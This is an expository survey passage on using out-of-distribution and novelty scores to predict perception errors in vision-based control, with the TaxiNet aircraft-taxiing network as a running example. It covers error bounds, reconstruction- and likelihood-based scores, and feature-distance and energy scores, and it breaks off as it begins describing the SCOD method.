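# Out-of-distribution scores as runtime predictors of perception error

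## Perception errors, error bounds and the runtime monitor

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score, or novelty score, measures how different each input to a running neural network looks from the network's training data. Engineers use these scores mostly for safety. When a neural network steers a car or an aircraft using camera images, nothing on board can check each of its outputs against the truth, so a high score is treated as a warning that the current output may be wrong. A monitor combines a novelty score with a threshold and raises an alarm when the score exceeds it.

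An out-of-distribution score warns of perception error only indirectly, because it measures how much an input differs from the training data rather than whether the network's output matches the real world. Much of the argument about these monitors is over how well such a difference predicts error.

### From camera to steering command

Vision-based control systems mostly share one layout. A camera takes a picture, or frame. A neural network turns the frame into a state estimate, a few numbers for where the vehicle is and which way it points. A controller, often a short formula that an engineer wrote by hand, turns the estimate into a steering command. The vehicle moves, the camera takes the next frame from the new position, and the loop begins again. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write one turn of the loop as

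x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h( x(t), e ) ) )

Here x(t) is the true state at step t, e is the environment (light, rain, fog), h is the camera together with the network, g is the controller and f is the physics of the vehicle. The environment enters this formula only through h, so fog affects the car's motion only by changing the image, which changes the estimate and then the steering.

A recurring example in this literature is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway or taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that estimates two numbers from one picture, the cross-track error (the plane's distance from the centreline in metres) and the heading error (the angle between the plane and the centreline). Despite their names, both quantities describe the plane's true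 state, so a plane 3 m off the line has a cross-track error of 3 m even if the network gets everything right. The perception error is the difference between the network's estimate and the true state.

Researchers now use the name TaxiNet for several networks that do this job. The one that Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a far smaller one that takes greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. They simulated a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in the X-Plane flight simulator, taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing that took one frame a second. Across 400 runs in ordinary daytime conditions, the plane was on average 0.29 m from the centreline after 20 seconds, and never much more than 1 m.

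The controller that goes with such a network can be very simple. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give it as

φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ

where p is the estimated cross-track error, θ the estimated heading error and φ the steering angle. Take a plane 2 m to the positive side of the line and pointing straight ahead. With a perfect estimate the formula gives −1.48, which turns the plane back towards the line. If the network instead places the plane 1 m on the other side, the formula gives +0.74 and the plane turns further away. The controller is doing exactly what its designers intended in both cases.

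### What the safety proof takes for granted

The formula gives a first indication of how much error in the estimates is acceptable. A constant error in the cross-track estimate produces a position error of the same size. For example, if the network's cross-track estimate is always 1 m too high and its heading estimate is exact, the plane settles where the formula gives zero. The estimated cross-track position there is zero, so the true position is −1 m.

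Whether that matters depends on what the system has to achieve. Boeing required TaxiNet to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. Păsăreanu and colleagues used looser limits from their industrial partner, at most 8 m from the line and at most 35 degrees of heading. A steady error of 3 m breaks Boeing's requirement but may well be compatible with the looser limits. The error bound is the set of perception errors under which the controller's safety argument still holds, and a violation is a frame whose perception error lies outside it. The bound depends on the whole system and its requirement, not just the network. It can also change with position. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*,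 point out that an error that does little harm to a fast drone in an empty hallway can be catastrophic next to a wall.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, give the assumption a formal shape. A perception contract is a function M that assigns to every true state x a set M(x) of estimates, and it has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment under consideration, the network's actual estimate falls inside M(x).
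- Correctness: the loop still meets its safety requirement if M replaces the network, so that at each step the controller may receive any estimate in M(x), including the worst one.

The error bound at x is the set obtained by subtracting the true state x from each estimate in M(x). The safety proof is by induction over time steps. The vehicle starts in a safe state. At each step, the estimate lies in M(x) by conformance, and every command that could follow from such an estimate leads to another safe state by correctness.

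A single violation breaks this chain, and the proof no longer covers what happens from that step on. The violation need not cause an accident, since a plane in the middle of a wide runway can usually survive a second of excessive perception error. The contract is a sufficient condition for safety, so it gives no information about whether a system that violates it is safe.

The correctness half is mathematics, but the conformance half is an empirical claim about a neural network. Li and colleagues accept that real networks will rarely satisfy it perfectly, so they sample n states and environments and measure the share of estimates that fall inside M(x). By a standard inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true share is no more than √(−ln δ / 2n) below the measured one. It takes about 23,000 labelled samples to be 99% sure that this gap is at most one percentage point. The guarantee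 holds only for the distribution that the samples came from.

Other proofs about taxiing have the same weakness. Katz and colleagues proved that their controller keeps the plane on the runway and brings it towards the centre, but they replaced the camera with an image generator trained on 10,000 frames from a 200 m stretch of one runway. The proof covers only images this generator can produce, so it does not cover a frame with a skid mark that the generator cannot draw. Păsăreanu and colleagues, who computed failure probabilities from 11,108 labelled images, assume that the distribution of inputs never shifts, and call relaxing this assumption a challenging task for future research.

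### The hidden error

Perception error can be measured directly in a simulator, because the true state is known. Fremont and colleagues used this to find which part of TaxiNet caused its failures. The plane reached the centreline within ten seconds and then stayed within 1.5 m of it in only 55% of about 4,000 simulated runs, and it left the runway in 9%. When they replayed the failed runs with the true position and heading fed to the controller instead of the network's estimates, every run succeeded, so the network caused all of the failures.

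That substitution is impossible on a real taxiway. Measuring the perception error requires the true state, and an aircraft with an instrument accurate enough to supply it would hardly need the network. Miao and colleagues make the same point about contracts, noting that M(x) is of no direct use in operation because x is unknown.

Miao and colleagues get around this by inverting the contract. They ask which true states could have produced the present estimate, and if any of them is dangerous, the controller acts on the riskiest. In simulated cruise control this kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios that had ended in a safety violation. They attribute the other 12 failures to places where the inverted contract did not match the network's behaviour. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, trained a second network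 to recognise frames from which TaxiNet would eventually steer off the runway. They needed 240,000 simulated frames, each labelled by computing where the plane would end up. Both methods need examples of the network's behaviour, labelled with the truth and collected beforehand in conditions like those the vehicle will meet.

Most novelty scores need only the training set, which the engineers already have, and no examples of failure. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes the reasoning behind them, which is that a network should do well on data like its training data and should not be expected to do well on anything else. Plenty of evidence supports the second claim. In the paper's example, a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes (cats, ships, trucks and so on) classifies 93.7% of the test images correctly. Brightening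 the same images by a factor of two lowers its accuracy to 80.4%, a factor of three to 55.2%, and a factor of four to 37.9%.

Novelty also affects the proof itself. The evidence that the network stays within its error bound comes from labelled frames, so it gives little support for the bound on a frame unlike any of them. The error on such a frame is not necessarily large.

When an alarm is raised, Gupta and colleagues hand control to a fallback controller, which they suggest might be a slower and safer algorithm, a human operator or a full stop. Păsăreanu and colleagues, who base their alarm on rules about the network's behaviour rather than novelty, let the system take another picture and give up after a set number of failures. Either response has drawbacks, and a false alarm, raised on a frame whose error is within the bound, brings them without any benefit. The opposite failure is a missed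 violation, where the error is outside the bound but the monitor raises no alarm. Adjusting the threshold to reduce one kind of failure tends to increase the other.

### Familiar frames, novel frames and the scope of a model

Familiar (in-distribution) frames come from the same distribution as the training data, and all other frames are novel (out-of-distribution). Under covariate shift, the image looks different because of rain, darkness or a dirty lens, for example, but the correct answer remains well defined. Semantic shift usually means that new kinds of object appear, such as a frog in front of a network trained only on cats and dogs. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) instead calls the frog "novelty" and uses "semantic shift" for known objects with odd attributes or in odd positions, like an overturned truck.

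A classifier cannot be right about the frog, because none of its possible answers is correct. But when a network estimates position from an image that includes an unfamiliar kind of vehicle beside the taxiway, the distance to the centreline still has a correct value, which the network may or may not estimate accurately. Nearly every unfamiliar input to TaxiNet therefore behaves like covariate shift. This is the harder case for a novelty monitor, because it may raise an alarm when the estimate is accurate.

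Besides novelty, Guérin and colleagues consider whether an input is out of model scope, meaning that the model gets it wrong. They write mainly about classifiers, whose answers are either right or wrong. An estimate in metres is almost never exactly right, so for a network like TaxiNet it is natural to count a frame as out of scope when its perception error falls outside the bound, which makes it a violation. Novelty depends on the training set, but being out of scope depends on the particular network, and two networks trained on the same frames will generally fail on different ones.

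Combining the two gives four cases. Fremont and colleagues' experiments include a plausible example of each, but the researchers scored whole 30-second runs rather than single frames, so assigning frames to the cases takes some inference.

| Frame | Perception error | Example from taxiing | An ideal novelty alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Within the bound | Midday, open stretch of runway (retrained network) | Silent, correctly |
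| Familiar | Violation | Crossing with another runway (retrained network) | Silent: a missed violation |
| Novel | Within the bound | Tyre mark on the runway (original network) | Sounds: a false alarm |
| Novel | Violation | Dim early morning (original network) | Sounds, correctly |

The early-morning row is based on a retraining result. Boeing supplied the original network without a description of its training images, and the network consistently failed to track the centreline in the early morning. Fremont and colleagues trained a new version on the same number of images, spread evenly from 6 am to 6 pm, and the problem went away. The most likely explanation is that the original training set had few early-morning images. The tyre mark is probably novel too, since the simulator needed a custom plug-in to draw it, but it had a negligible effect on the original network.

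The crossing is the most instructive of the four because the retrained network failed there even though its training data covered the area. The new training images came evenly from the first 2,000 m of runway, so roughly one in thirteen showed the 150 m stretch around the crossing. The network failed because neither the centreline nor the edge markings of the runway are visible at the crossing in the simulation images. A further network, trained with many more frames from that area, rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. The extra frames made the area more familiar, but the markings were still not visible in them.

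A novelty monitor can serve as an error alarm only to the extent that familiar inputs rarely violate the error bound and novel inputs rarely stay within it. Guérin and colleagues found exceptions of both kinds when they tested image classifiers, and two taxiing scenes from Chakraborty and Bansal show how hard these are to avoid. At one spot, in the morning, their TaxiNet mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the plane off the edge. From the same spot, the plane taxied normally when they covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to matter. At another spot 80 m further on, the plane taxied normally in the morning but left the runway at night, when the network could not detect the centreline.

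If novelty is judged by light alone, no choice of training light sorts these four scenes correctly. With daytime training images, the morning failure at the first spot is familiar and the harmless night frame there is novel. With night training images, the night failure at the second spot is familiar and the harmless daytime frame there is novel. With both, all four scenes are familiar, including the two failures.

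Judging novelty by brightness is an arbitrary choice, though, and Guérin and colleagues regard this as the first problem with the approach. Their images get steadily harder for the network as they are brightened, with no point at which they stop being familiar. The usual convention counts a dataset's own test images as familiar and images from another dataset, or distorted copies, as novel. But images have so many dimensions that even the test images lie outside the region the training images span, so strictly speaking only the training images are indisputably familiar.

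The taxiing system of Julian and colleagues crops and shrinks each camera frame before it reaches the network, and shifts the pixel values so that their average is always the same. This processing is meant to help the network cope with different light. A dusk frame that is clearly novel as a photograph may therefore be quite ordinary once processed, so whether a monitor flags it can depend on which of the two images its designer chose to score.

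Guérin and colleagues mention one definition that avoids the ambiguity. Under it, a set of images is out-of-distribution when the network's accuracy on the set drops below a preset level. But the definition applies to sets, and a monitor has to judge one frame at a time.

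## Novelty scores computed from the image: reconstruction error and likelihood

Some novelty scores compare a camera frame with the training images without using the perception network. Such a score flags the same frames for every network trained on those images, even if the networks fail on different frames.

### Image statistics

The simplest scores summarise the frame in a few measurements. Mean brightness is the average pixel value, and saturation measures how far the colours are from grey. Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels at brightness level i. It is zero for a blank image and 8 bits for one that uses all 256 levels equally. Edge density is the share of pixels where the brightness changes sharply. An engineer computes each statistic for every training image and sets limits at, for example, the 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles. The monitor raises an alarm when any statistic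 of the current frame falls outside its limits. With these limits, each statistic flags 1% of the training frames, so four of them together flag between 1% and 4%.

Limits like these take almost no computation, and they respond to night, glare, dense fog or a dead camera. But they don't depend on where things are in the picture. The patch that stopped TaxiNet from following the wrong marking in Chakraborty and Bansal's morning scene probably wouldn't have changed any of the four numbers much.

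### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. The one that Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019) built for a steering system, in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, takes greyscale images of 60 by 160 pixels, with values between 0 and 1. Its hidden layers have 64, 16 and 64 units, so 16 numbers have to represent all 9,600 pixels. The standard way to train such a network is to minimise the average squared difference between the image x and its reconstruction y:

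E(x) = (1/K) Σₖ (xₖ − yₖ)²

Here K is the number of pixels. At runtime the same E(x) serves as the novelty score. The 16 numbers can encode only the main ways in which the training images differ, such as where the road bends, and the rest of the network fills in what those images have in common. When a frame comes from a very different place, the network still tends to output something like the training road, so the error is large. The usual threshold is the 99th percentile of E over the training images.

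The score can stay below the threshold even when a feature the network needs disappears, as an example with made-up but plausible numbers shows. The reconstruction of an ordinary frame is off by 0.05 at every pixel, so E = 0.0025, and the threshold is 0.006. The centreline, which the network needs and which covers 150 pixels, then fades until it is as dark as the road, while the reconstruction still shows it 0.4 brighter. Those pixels add 150 × 0.16 / 9,600 = 0.0025, so the score rises only to 0.005 and the monitor raises no alarm.

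In a second frame the line is perfect, but unfamiliar clouds fill the top third of the picture, and the reconstruction is off by 0.15 at each of those 3,200 pixels. This brings the score to about 0.009, and the monitor raises an alarm over clouds that should not affect the steering. The formula weights every pixel equally, so a large unimportant region can outweigh a small important one.

Reconstruction error also depends on how much detail a frame contains. Sixteen numbers cannot encode every leaf and crack, so reconstructions are blurry, and a busy frame has a larger error than a plain one even when both are familiar. A novel frame with little detail, such as a road in thick fog, may be easy to reconstruct. Chen and colleagues found that their pixel-error autoencoder blurred familiar street images so badly that its reconstructions looked much like those of novel ones.

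They built on work by Richter and Roy, who had used the same score successfully on a model race car driving through a hallway. Richter and Roy warned that it would not be effective for more varied images, such as those from real roads.

### Variational autoencoders

In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for each number in the code, and the decoder works from a code z drawn at random from that distribution. Training maximises

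E[ log p(x | z) ] − ½ Σⱼ ( μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1 )

Either term can serve as a novelty score. The first is the reconstruction probability. To compute it, the monitor draws several codes for the frame, calculates the log probability the decoder assigns to the actual pixels under each code, and averages the results. A low average marks the frame as novel. If the decoder assumes the same uncertainty at every pixel, this score is equivalent to the squared error, up to constants. If it predicts a separate variance for each pixel, errors count less where the training images were hard to predict. That should help with clouds if the training set had many varied skies. The score still measures how predictable each pixel is, and a predictable pixel may or may not matter for steering.

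The second term is the latent divergence, which measures how far the code distribution lies from a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1. A code number with those values contributes 0, and one with mean 3 and variance 1 contributes 4.5. A large total means the encoder has placed the frame far from where it usually places training images. But the encoder learns only from the training images, so it can still place a novel frame near the centre.

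Koutsoukos's Vanderbilt University slides, *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the simpler squared error, computed once for each of several sampled reconstructions. Running the monitor takes about as much computation as running the perception network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020) consider this extra computation a drawback of such detectors, because a car has limited hardware and must react in real time.

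### Reconstructing the saliency map

Chen and colleagues tried to make reconstruction depend on the task by using the steering network. Their method combines the activations of the network's deep layers with the finer ones of its early layers to compute a saliency map, an image showing which pixels contributed most to the steering output. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct these maps instead of the camera images. Clouds should have little effect on the score, since they contribute little to steering. Chen and colleagues expected a novel image to produce a garbled map. As a check, they trained a second network on random steering angles, and its map did not pick out the edge of the road as the properly trained network's map did.

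They also replaced the squared error with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch:

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ( (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂) )

For each patch of 11 by 11 pixels, μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance, σₓᵧ the covariance between the two images, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. An SSIM of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means none. Chen and colleagues compare squared error with SSIM on two altered versions of one photograph, one with added noise and one brightened. The squared errors are almost equal, 91.7 and 90.6, but the SSIM values are 0.64 and 0.98. Earlier research suggests that noise disturbs convolutional networks more than brightening does, so the SSIM ranking is more useful here.

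The main test used a public set of over 45,000 street images from Mountain View, California, for training, and images from a model car on an indoor track as the novel ones. The average SSIM between saliency map and reconstruction was about 0.7 on 500 held-out street images and almost 0 on 500 indoor images, and the monitor flagged every indoor image. Squared error on the saliency maps separated the two sets less clearly, and squared error on the raw images did worst. When the novel images were street images with added noise, only SSIM separated them, and by a smaller margin, because the noisy images still contained the lane markings.

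The main test was easy because an indoor track is very different from a Californian street. More importantly, Chen and colleagues never compared the score with the steering error, and they say explicitly that they do not aim to determine whether the network's output is correct.

The method may also miss the worst errors. When TaxiNet followed the wrong marking, a saliency map would presumably have shown a bright streak along a painted line, much as it does when the network is right. Koutsoukos proposes a variant that multiplies the reconstruction error by the saliency map, but it has a similar weakness. In the frame with the faded centreline, the network may no longer respond to the pixels where the line used to be, in which case the map would give them little weight.

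### Density models

A density model aims at novelty more directly. It learns a probability density p(x) over images, and the novelty score is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x). A normalizing flow can compute this exactly. It consists of an invertible function f that turns an image x into a vector z of the same size, and training shapes f so that the vectors of the training images follow a standard normal distribution. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

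log p(x) = log p_z( f(x) ) + log | det ∂f/∂x |

The first term is the density of z under the normal distribution. The second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x, so that the total probability remains one.

For example, suppose an image has a single pixel whose brightness in training averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A suitable f is f(x) = 10(x − 0.5), which stretches space tenfold everywhere, so the second term is always ln 10 ≈ 2.30. A brightness of 0.5 gives z = 0 and log p = −0.92 + 2.30 = 1.38, so the score is −1.38. A brightness of 0.8 gives z = 3 and log p = −5.42 + 2.30 = −3.12, so the score is 3.12.

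For real images, f is a stack of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to predict how to shift and scale the others. Because the density must integrate to one, raising it on the training images lowers it elsewhere, so it seems natural to expect lower density on novel images.

### Why novel images can get higher likelihood

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where lower means likelier, unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the house numbers were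 likelier by an average of about 3,300 bits per image.

The same thing happened with a flow trained on pictures of clothing (2.958 for unseen clothing, 1.833 for handwritten digits) and with two other kinds of density model. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs than to house numbers. Averaging five separately trained flows made no difference. Images of a single constant colour had the best score, 0.589.

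Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result with an approximation for flows in which the stretching term is the same for every image. If the two collections have the same average image, the novel one's advantage in log-likelihood is roughly

−(1/2σ²) Σ_c α_c² ( V_c(novel) − V_c(training) )

where c runs over the three colour channels, V_c is the variance of the pixel values in that channel summed over the image, α_c depends on the flow's weights and σ² is the variance of the normal distribution. The house numbers vary less in every channel (49.6 against 61.9 in the first, for example), so the expression is positive whatever the weights are. In the paper's phrase, the house numbers simply "sit inside of" the photographs, with about the same mean and a smaller spread. Accordingly, moving the pixels of any image towards mid-grey raised its likelihood.

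This property is worrying in a driving monitor because fog also greys an image. A flow trained in clear weather could therefore assign a higher likelihood to a foggy road than to its own training frames, although Nalisnick and colleagues tested only standard image datasets. A lower limit on entropy or edge density would catch a constant image or a very foggy one.

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) traces the failure to the flow's coupling layers. A flow assigns an image high likelihood when these layers can predict the pixels they change from the pixels they leave unchanged. In the usual designs, the unchanged pixels are immediate neighbours of the changed ones, and neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture. A flow trained on clothing can therefore predict the pixels of a handwritten digit well, including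 its black background.

They then changed the layers so that each predicted one half of the image from the other half. The first layer could not do this, but the later ones could, even for digits. The first layer had learned to encode information about the top half in the bottom half, where the next layer could recover it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that fitting the training images does not by itself determine which novel images get a low likelihood. For any model with a bounded density, one can draw a ball around each training image, small enough that the balls together hold at most half of the total probability, and then move the remaining probability to a tiny region around some chosen novel images. The new model fits the training images equally well, because their density has not changed, but the density on the novel images can be made as high as one likes. The likelihood of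 novel images therefore depends on the design of the model, and flows give high likelihoods to smooth, structured images of any kind.

Two changes to the design helped in part. Restricting the information that passes through each layer made the flow trained on clothing assign higher likelihood to clothing than to digits, but a flow trained on celebrity faces still assigned slightly higher likelihood to house numbers than to faces. Training the flow on the features of a separate image classifier worked much better. Such results are usually given as an AUROC, the probability that a random novel image gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With features, the AUROC was close to 1 for the flows trained on faces and on house numbers, and 0.73 for the flow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs when tested against house numbers. Memory is another reason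 to use features. Nitsch and colleagues note that flows need too much memory for larger inputs, and that other researchers have therefore applied them only to a network's compressed features.

### Typicality tests and likelihood ratios

One repair keeps the density model and changes the question. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues start from a fact about high dimensions. The density of a standard normal distribution in d dimensions is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d from it. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, that is about 55 standard deviations away. A point at the centre has the highest density of all and almost never occurs. The test therefore looks for scores that are unusual in either direction. For a batch of M images it computes

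| (1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H |

where H is the average score of the training images, and flags the batch if the result exceeds a threshold.

With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs and all batches of ten house-number images, but only about 1% of familiar batches. Batches are a problem for a runtime monitor, however. The taxiing system of Julian and colleagues takes one frame a second, so collecting ten frames would take ten seconds, in which the aircraft would travel about 50 m. Those frames would resemble each other, whereas the test assumes independent images. Kirichenko and colleagues also object that real inputs seldom come in batches that are entirely familiar or entirely novel.

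Even large batches do not help distinguish some pairs of datasets. A flow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs nearly the same distribution of likelihoods as the faces, so no likelihood threshold could separate the two.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blamed the background. In their clothing model, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood. To cancel this effect they trained a second, background model on copies of the training images in which a random 10 to 20% or so of the pixels had new values. This noise destroys the objects but leaves the general statistics in place. The score is the difference

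log p(x) − log p_background(x)

and low values indicate novelty. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, it raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931. The method has settings to tune, such as the amount of noise, and Ren and colleagues chose them with the help of other novel images, in this case greyed CIFAR-10 photographs.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) proposes a correction that takes less compute and needs no second model. It adjusts the likelihood for the image's complexity. According to *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022), both corrections amount to a likelihood ratio against a stand-in density for novel data. They work to the extent that real novel images resemble samples from that density. *Resultant* (2024) derives a compatible result algebraically, that the ratio improves on the plain likelihood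 only if the background model gives novel images a higher average likelihood than familiar ones, which is not guaranteed.

For a system like TaxiNet, the likelihood ratio may also remove information that matters. Ren and colleagues define a novel input as one from a class absent from the training data, and for detecting such inputs the background is a nuisance. During taxiing, the runway remains a runway while the light and weather change, and those changes largely affect overall image statistics. A score that cancels those statistics could miss the frames on which the network is likely to fail.

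### Better density models and worse detectors

Density models have improved a great deal since 2018, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better models alone cannot fix these failures. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image x is novel depends on the ratio p(x | novel) / p(x), and even a perfect model of p(x) gives only the denominator.

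Their simplest example has one dimension. Familiar points follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel points one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model is also a normal distribution with variance 1, and only its mean can change. A mean of 0 fits the familiar data perfectly, but then a familiar point at −2 gets the same novelty score as a novel point at 2, and the AUROC is about 0.86. If the model's mean is moved far to the left, the model fits the familiar data very badly, but the score now increases from left to right and the AUROC rises to about 0.92. The worse model separates the two groups better because its mean happens to be wrong in the direction away from the novel points. An engineer who does not know what the novel frames will look like cannot choose such an error on purpose.

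The same conflict appeared in experiments by Li, Lu and colleagues. They fitted normal distributions to a classifier's features for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, then degraded the fit step by step. Each step improved detection of novel images. Among flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, those with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs.

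They also tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures, using its training loss on an image as the novelty score. This score failed badly. They consider typicality closer than density to what a monitor needs, but typicality has several possible definitions. The choice among them can be arbitrary, and different definitions can lead to very different detectors.

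## Novelty scores computed inside the network: feature distance, energy and curvature

Kirichenko and colleagues got much better results from a flow when they trained it on a classifier's features instead of pixels. Other scores drop the density model and directly use numbers the perception network computes on the way to its answer. These scores can be added to a trained network without retraining it. Unlike scores computed from the image alone, they depend on the particular network.

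### Distance between features

A network's features are usually the outputs of its last hidden layer. The final layer computes the answer from them, often as a weighted sum. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 2,048 features.

To set up a Mahalanobis score, the engineer runs every training image through the finished network and records its feature vector h. From these vectors the engineer computes the mean μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary, separately and together, around those means. At runtime the score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

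min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales the features, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where the training images varied little. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, compare this with checking each feature on its own, for instance by raising an alarm when one lies more than three standard deviations from its mean. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both pass the separate checks. The second point is much more unusual because the two features normally rise and fall together, and its Mahalanobis distance is 8.9, compared with 2.1 for the first.

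When the feature vector is long, a distance score can miss a large change in one direction. If D features follow a normal distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar frame averages D, with a standard deviation of √(2D). With 100 features, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is about 14. A shift of three standard deviations in the one direction that determines the network's answer adds only 9 on average, which is within the ordinary variation.

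The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the training data. The engineer stores the feature vectors of the training images, each divided by its length. At runtime the score is the distance from the new frame's vector to the k-th closest stored one:

‖ z − z₍ₖ₎ ‖, with z = h / ‖h‖

Searching the stored vectors takes time, which Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) call the method's main drawback in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

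### Boxes around the activations

Researchers in formal verification developed a cruder score that fits more naturally into a safety proof. For each neuron i in a chosen layer, the engineer records the smallest and largest values over the whole dataset and widens the range by a small margin δ:

mᵢ = min fᵢ(x) − δ, Mᵢ = max fᵢ(x) + δ

The monitor raises an alarm when any neuron leaves its interval [mᵢ, Mᵢ]. By construction, it stays silent on every image in the dataset.

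Cheng and colleagues explain that the box makes it feasible to verify part of a large network. A solver has to show that no combination of neuron values inside the box makes the remaining layers produce an output the engineer has listed as unsafe. The solver can ignore the camera image and the earlier layers. The result holds only while the neuron values stay inside the box, which the monitor checks on every frame.

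For a taxiing network, a solver might prove in this way that the estimated cross-track error never exceeds 12 m while the monitor raises no alarm. It could not prove that the estimate is within 1 m of the truth, because the calculation does not include the true position. The box therefore supports a limit on the network's output, but the contracts described earlier require a limit on its error.

A box also includes combinations of values that never occurred together, such as the point (2, −2) above, and one odd training image is enough to widen an interval. Cheng and colleagues describe two remedies. The first sorts the training vectors into clusters and draws a box around each. The second records which neurons were above a threshold for each training image, as a pattern of zeros and ones, and raises an alarm when a new pattern differs from every recorded one in more than κ places.

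### Softmax probability and energy

A classifier's final layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_C into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability a classifier gives any class, and one minus it serves as a novelty score. It takes almost no computation, but the classifier has to divide all its probability among the classes it has, even when the input belongs to none of them. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network assigned some digit a probability above 0.95. Dividing the logits by a constant such as 3 before softmax spreads the probabilities out, which made it possible to filter out many of the clothing pictures.

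The energy score uses the same logits without normalising them:

−log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If one image gives the logits (10, 0, 0) and another gives (2, −8, −8), both get a top softmax probability of 0.9999, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Their energy scores are −10 and −2, so the second image counts as more novel. The idea is that a network responds more weakly overall to images unlike those it was trained on.

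### Regression networks have no logits

Neither logit score is meaningful for a network like TaxiNet, which outputs an estimate in metres. With a single output y, softmax gives exp(y)/exp(y), which is always 1. The energy score becomes −y, so it would rank frames by the plane's estimated position. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021) could only use a constant score of 1 for every input as their simple regression baseline in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*.

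An engineer can get logits by dividing the output into classes, for instance twenty one-metre classes between −10 m and 10 m. The top probability can then be a poor guide to error. If the plane is exactly 3 m from the line, on the boundary between two classes, a good network should split its probability between them, so the top probability is about 0.5 even though both classes are nearly right. But a network that mistakes another marking for the centreline may put 0.99 on a class several metres away.

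Another option is to train several networks and use the variance of their estimates. Sharma and colleagues used five networks as a benchmark. All five must be trained and run on board, and networks trained on the same images may well make the same mistake.

Feature distance carries over more easily, because regression networks have features too. Without classes there is only one mean, and the Mahalanobis score becomes (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ). The nearest-neighbour score divides each feature vector by its length, which can discard information that matters for regression. If the estimate is a weighted sum of the features, doubling every feature doubles the estimate but leaves the normalised vector unchanged, so it is probably better to keep the original lengths.

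### Sensitivity to the weights

The other kind of score that works for regression measures how much the estimate depends on weights that the training data did not determine. Many settings of the weights fit the training images about equally well. The score is low if all of them would give nearly the same estimate for a new frame, and high if their estimates would differ, because the network's estimate then depends partly on chance in training.

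Sharma and colleagues turned this idea into a score called SCOD. For a network with one output, the procedure is as follows.

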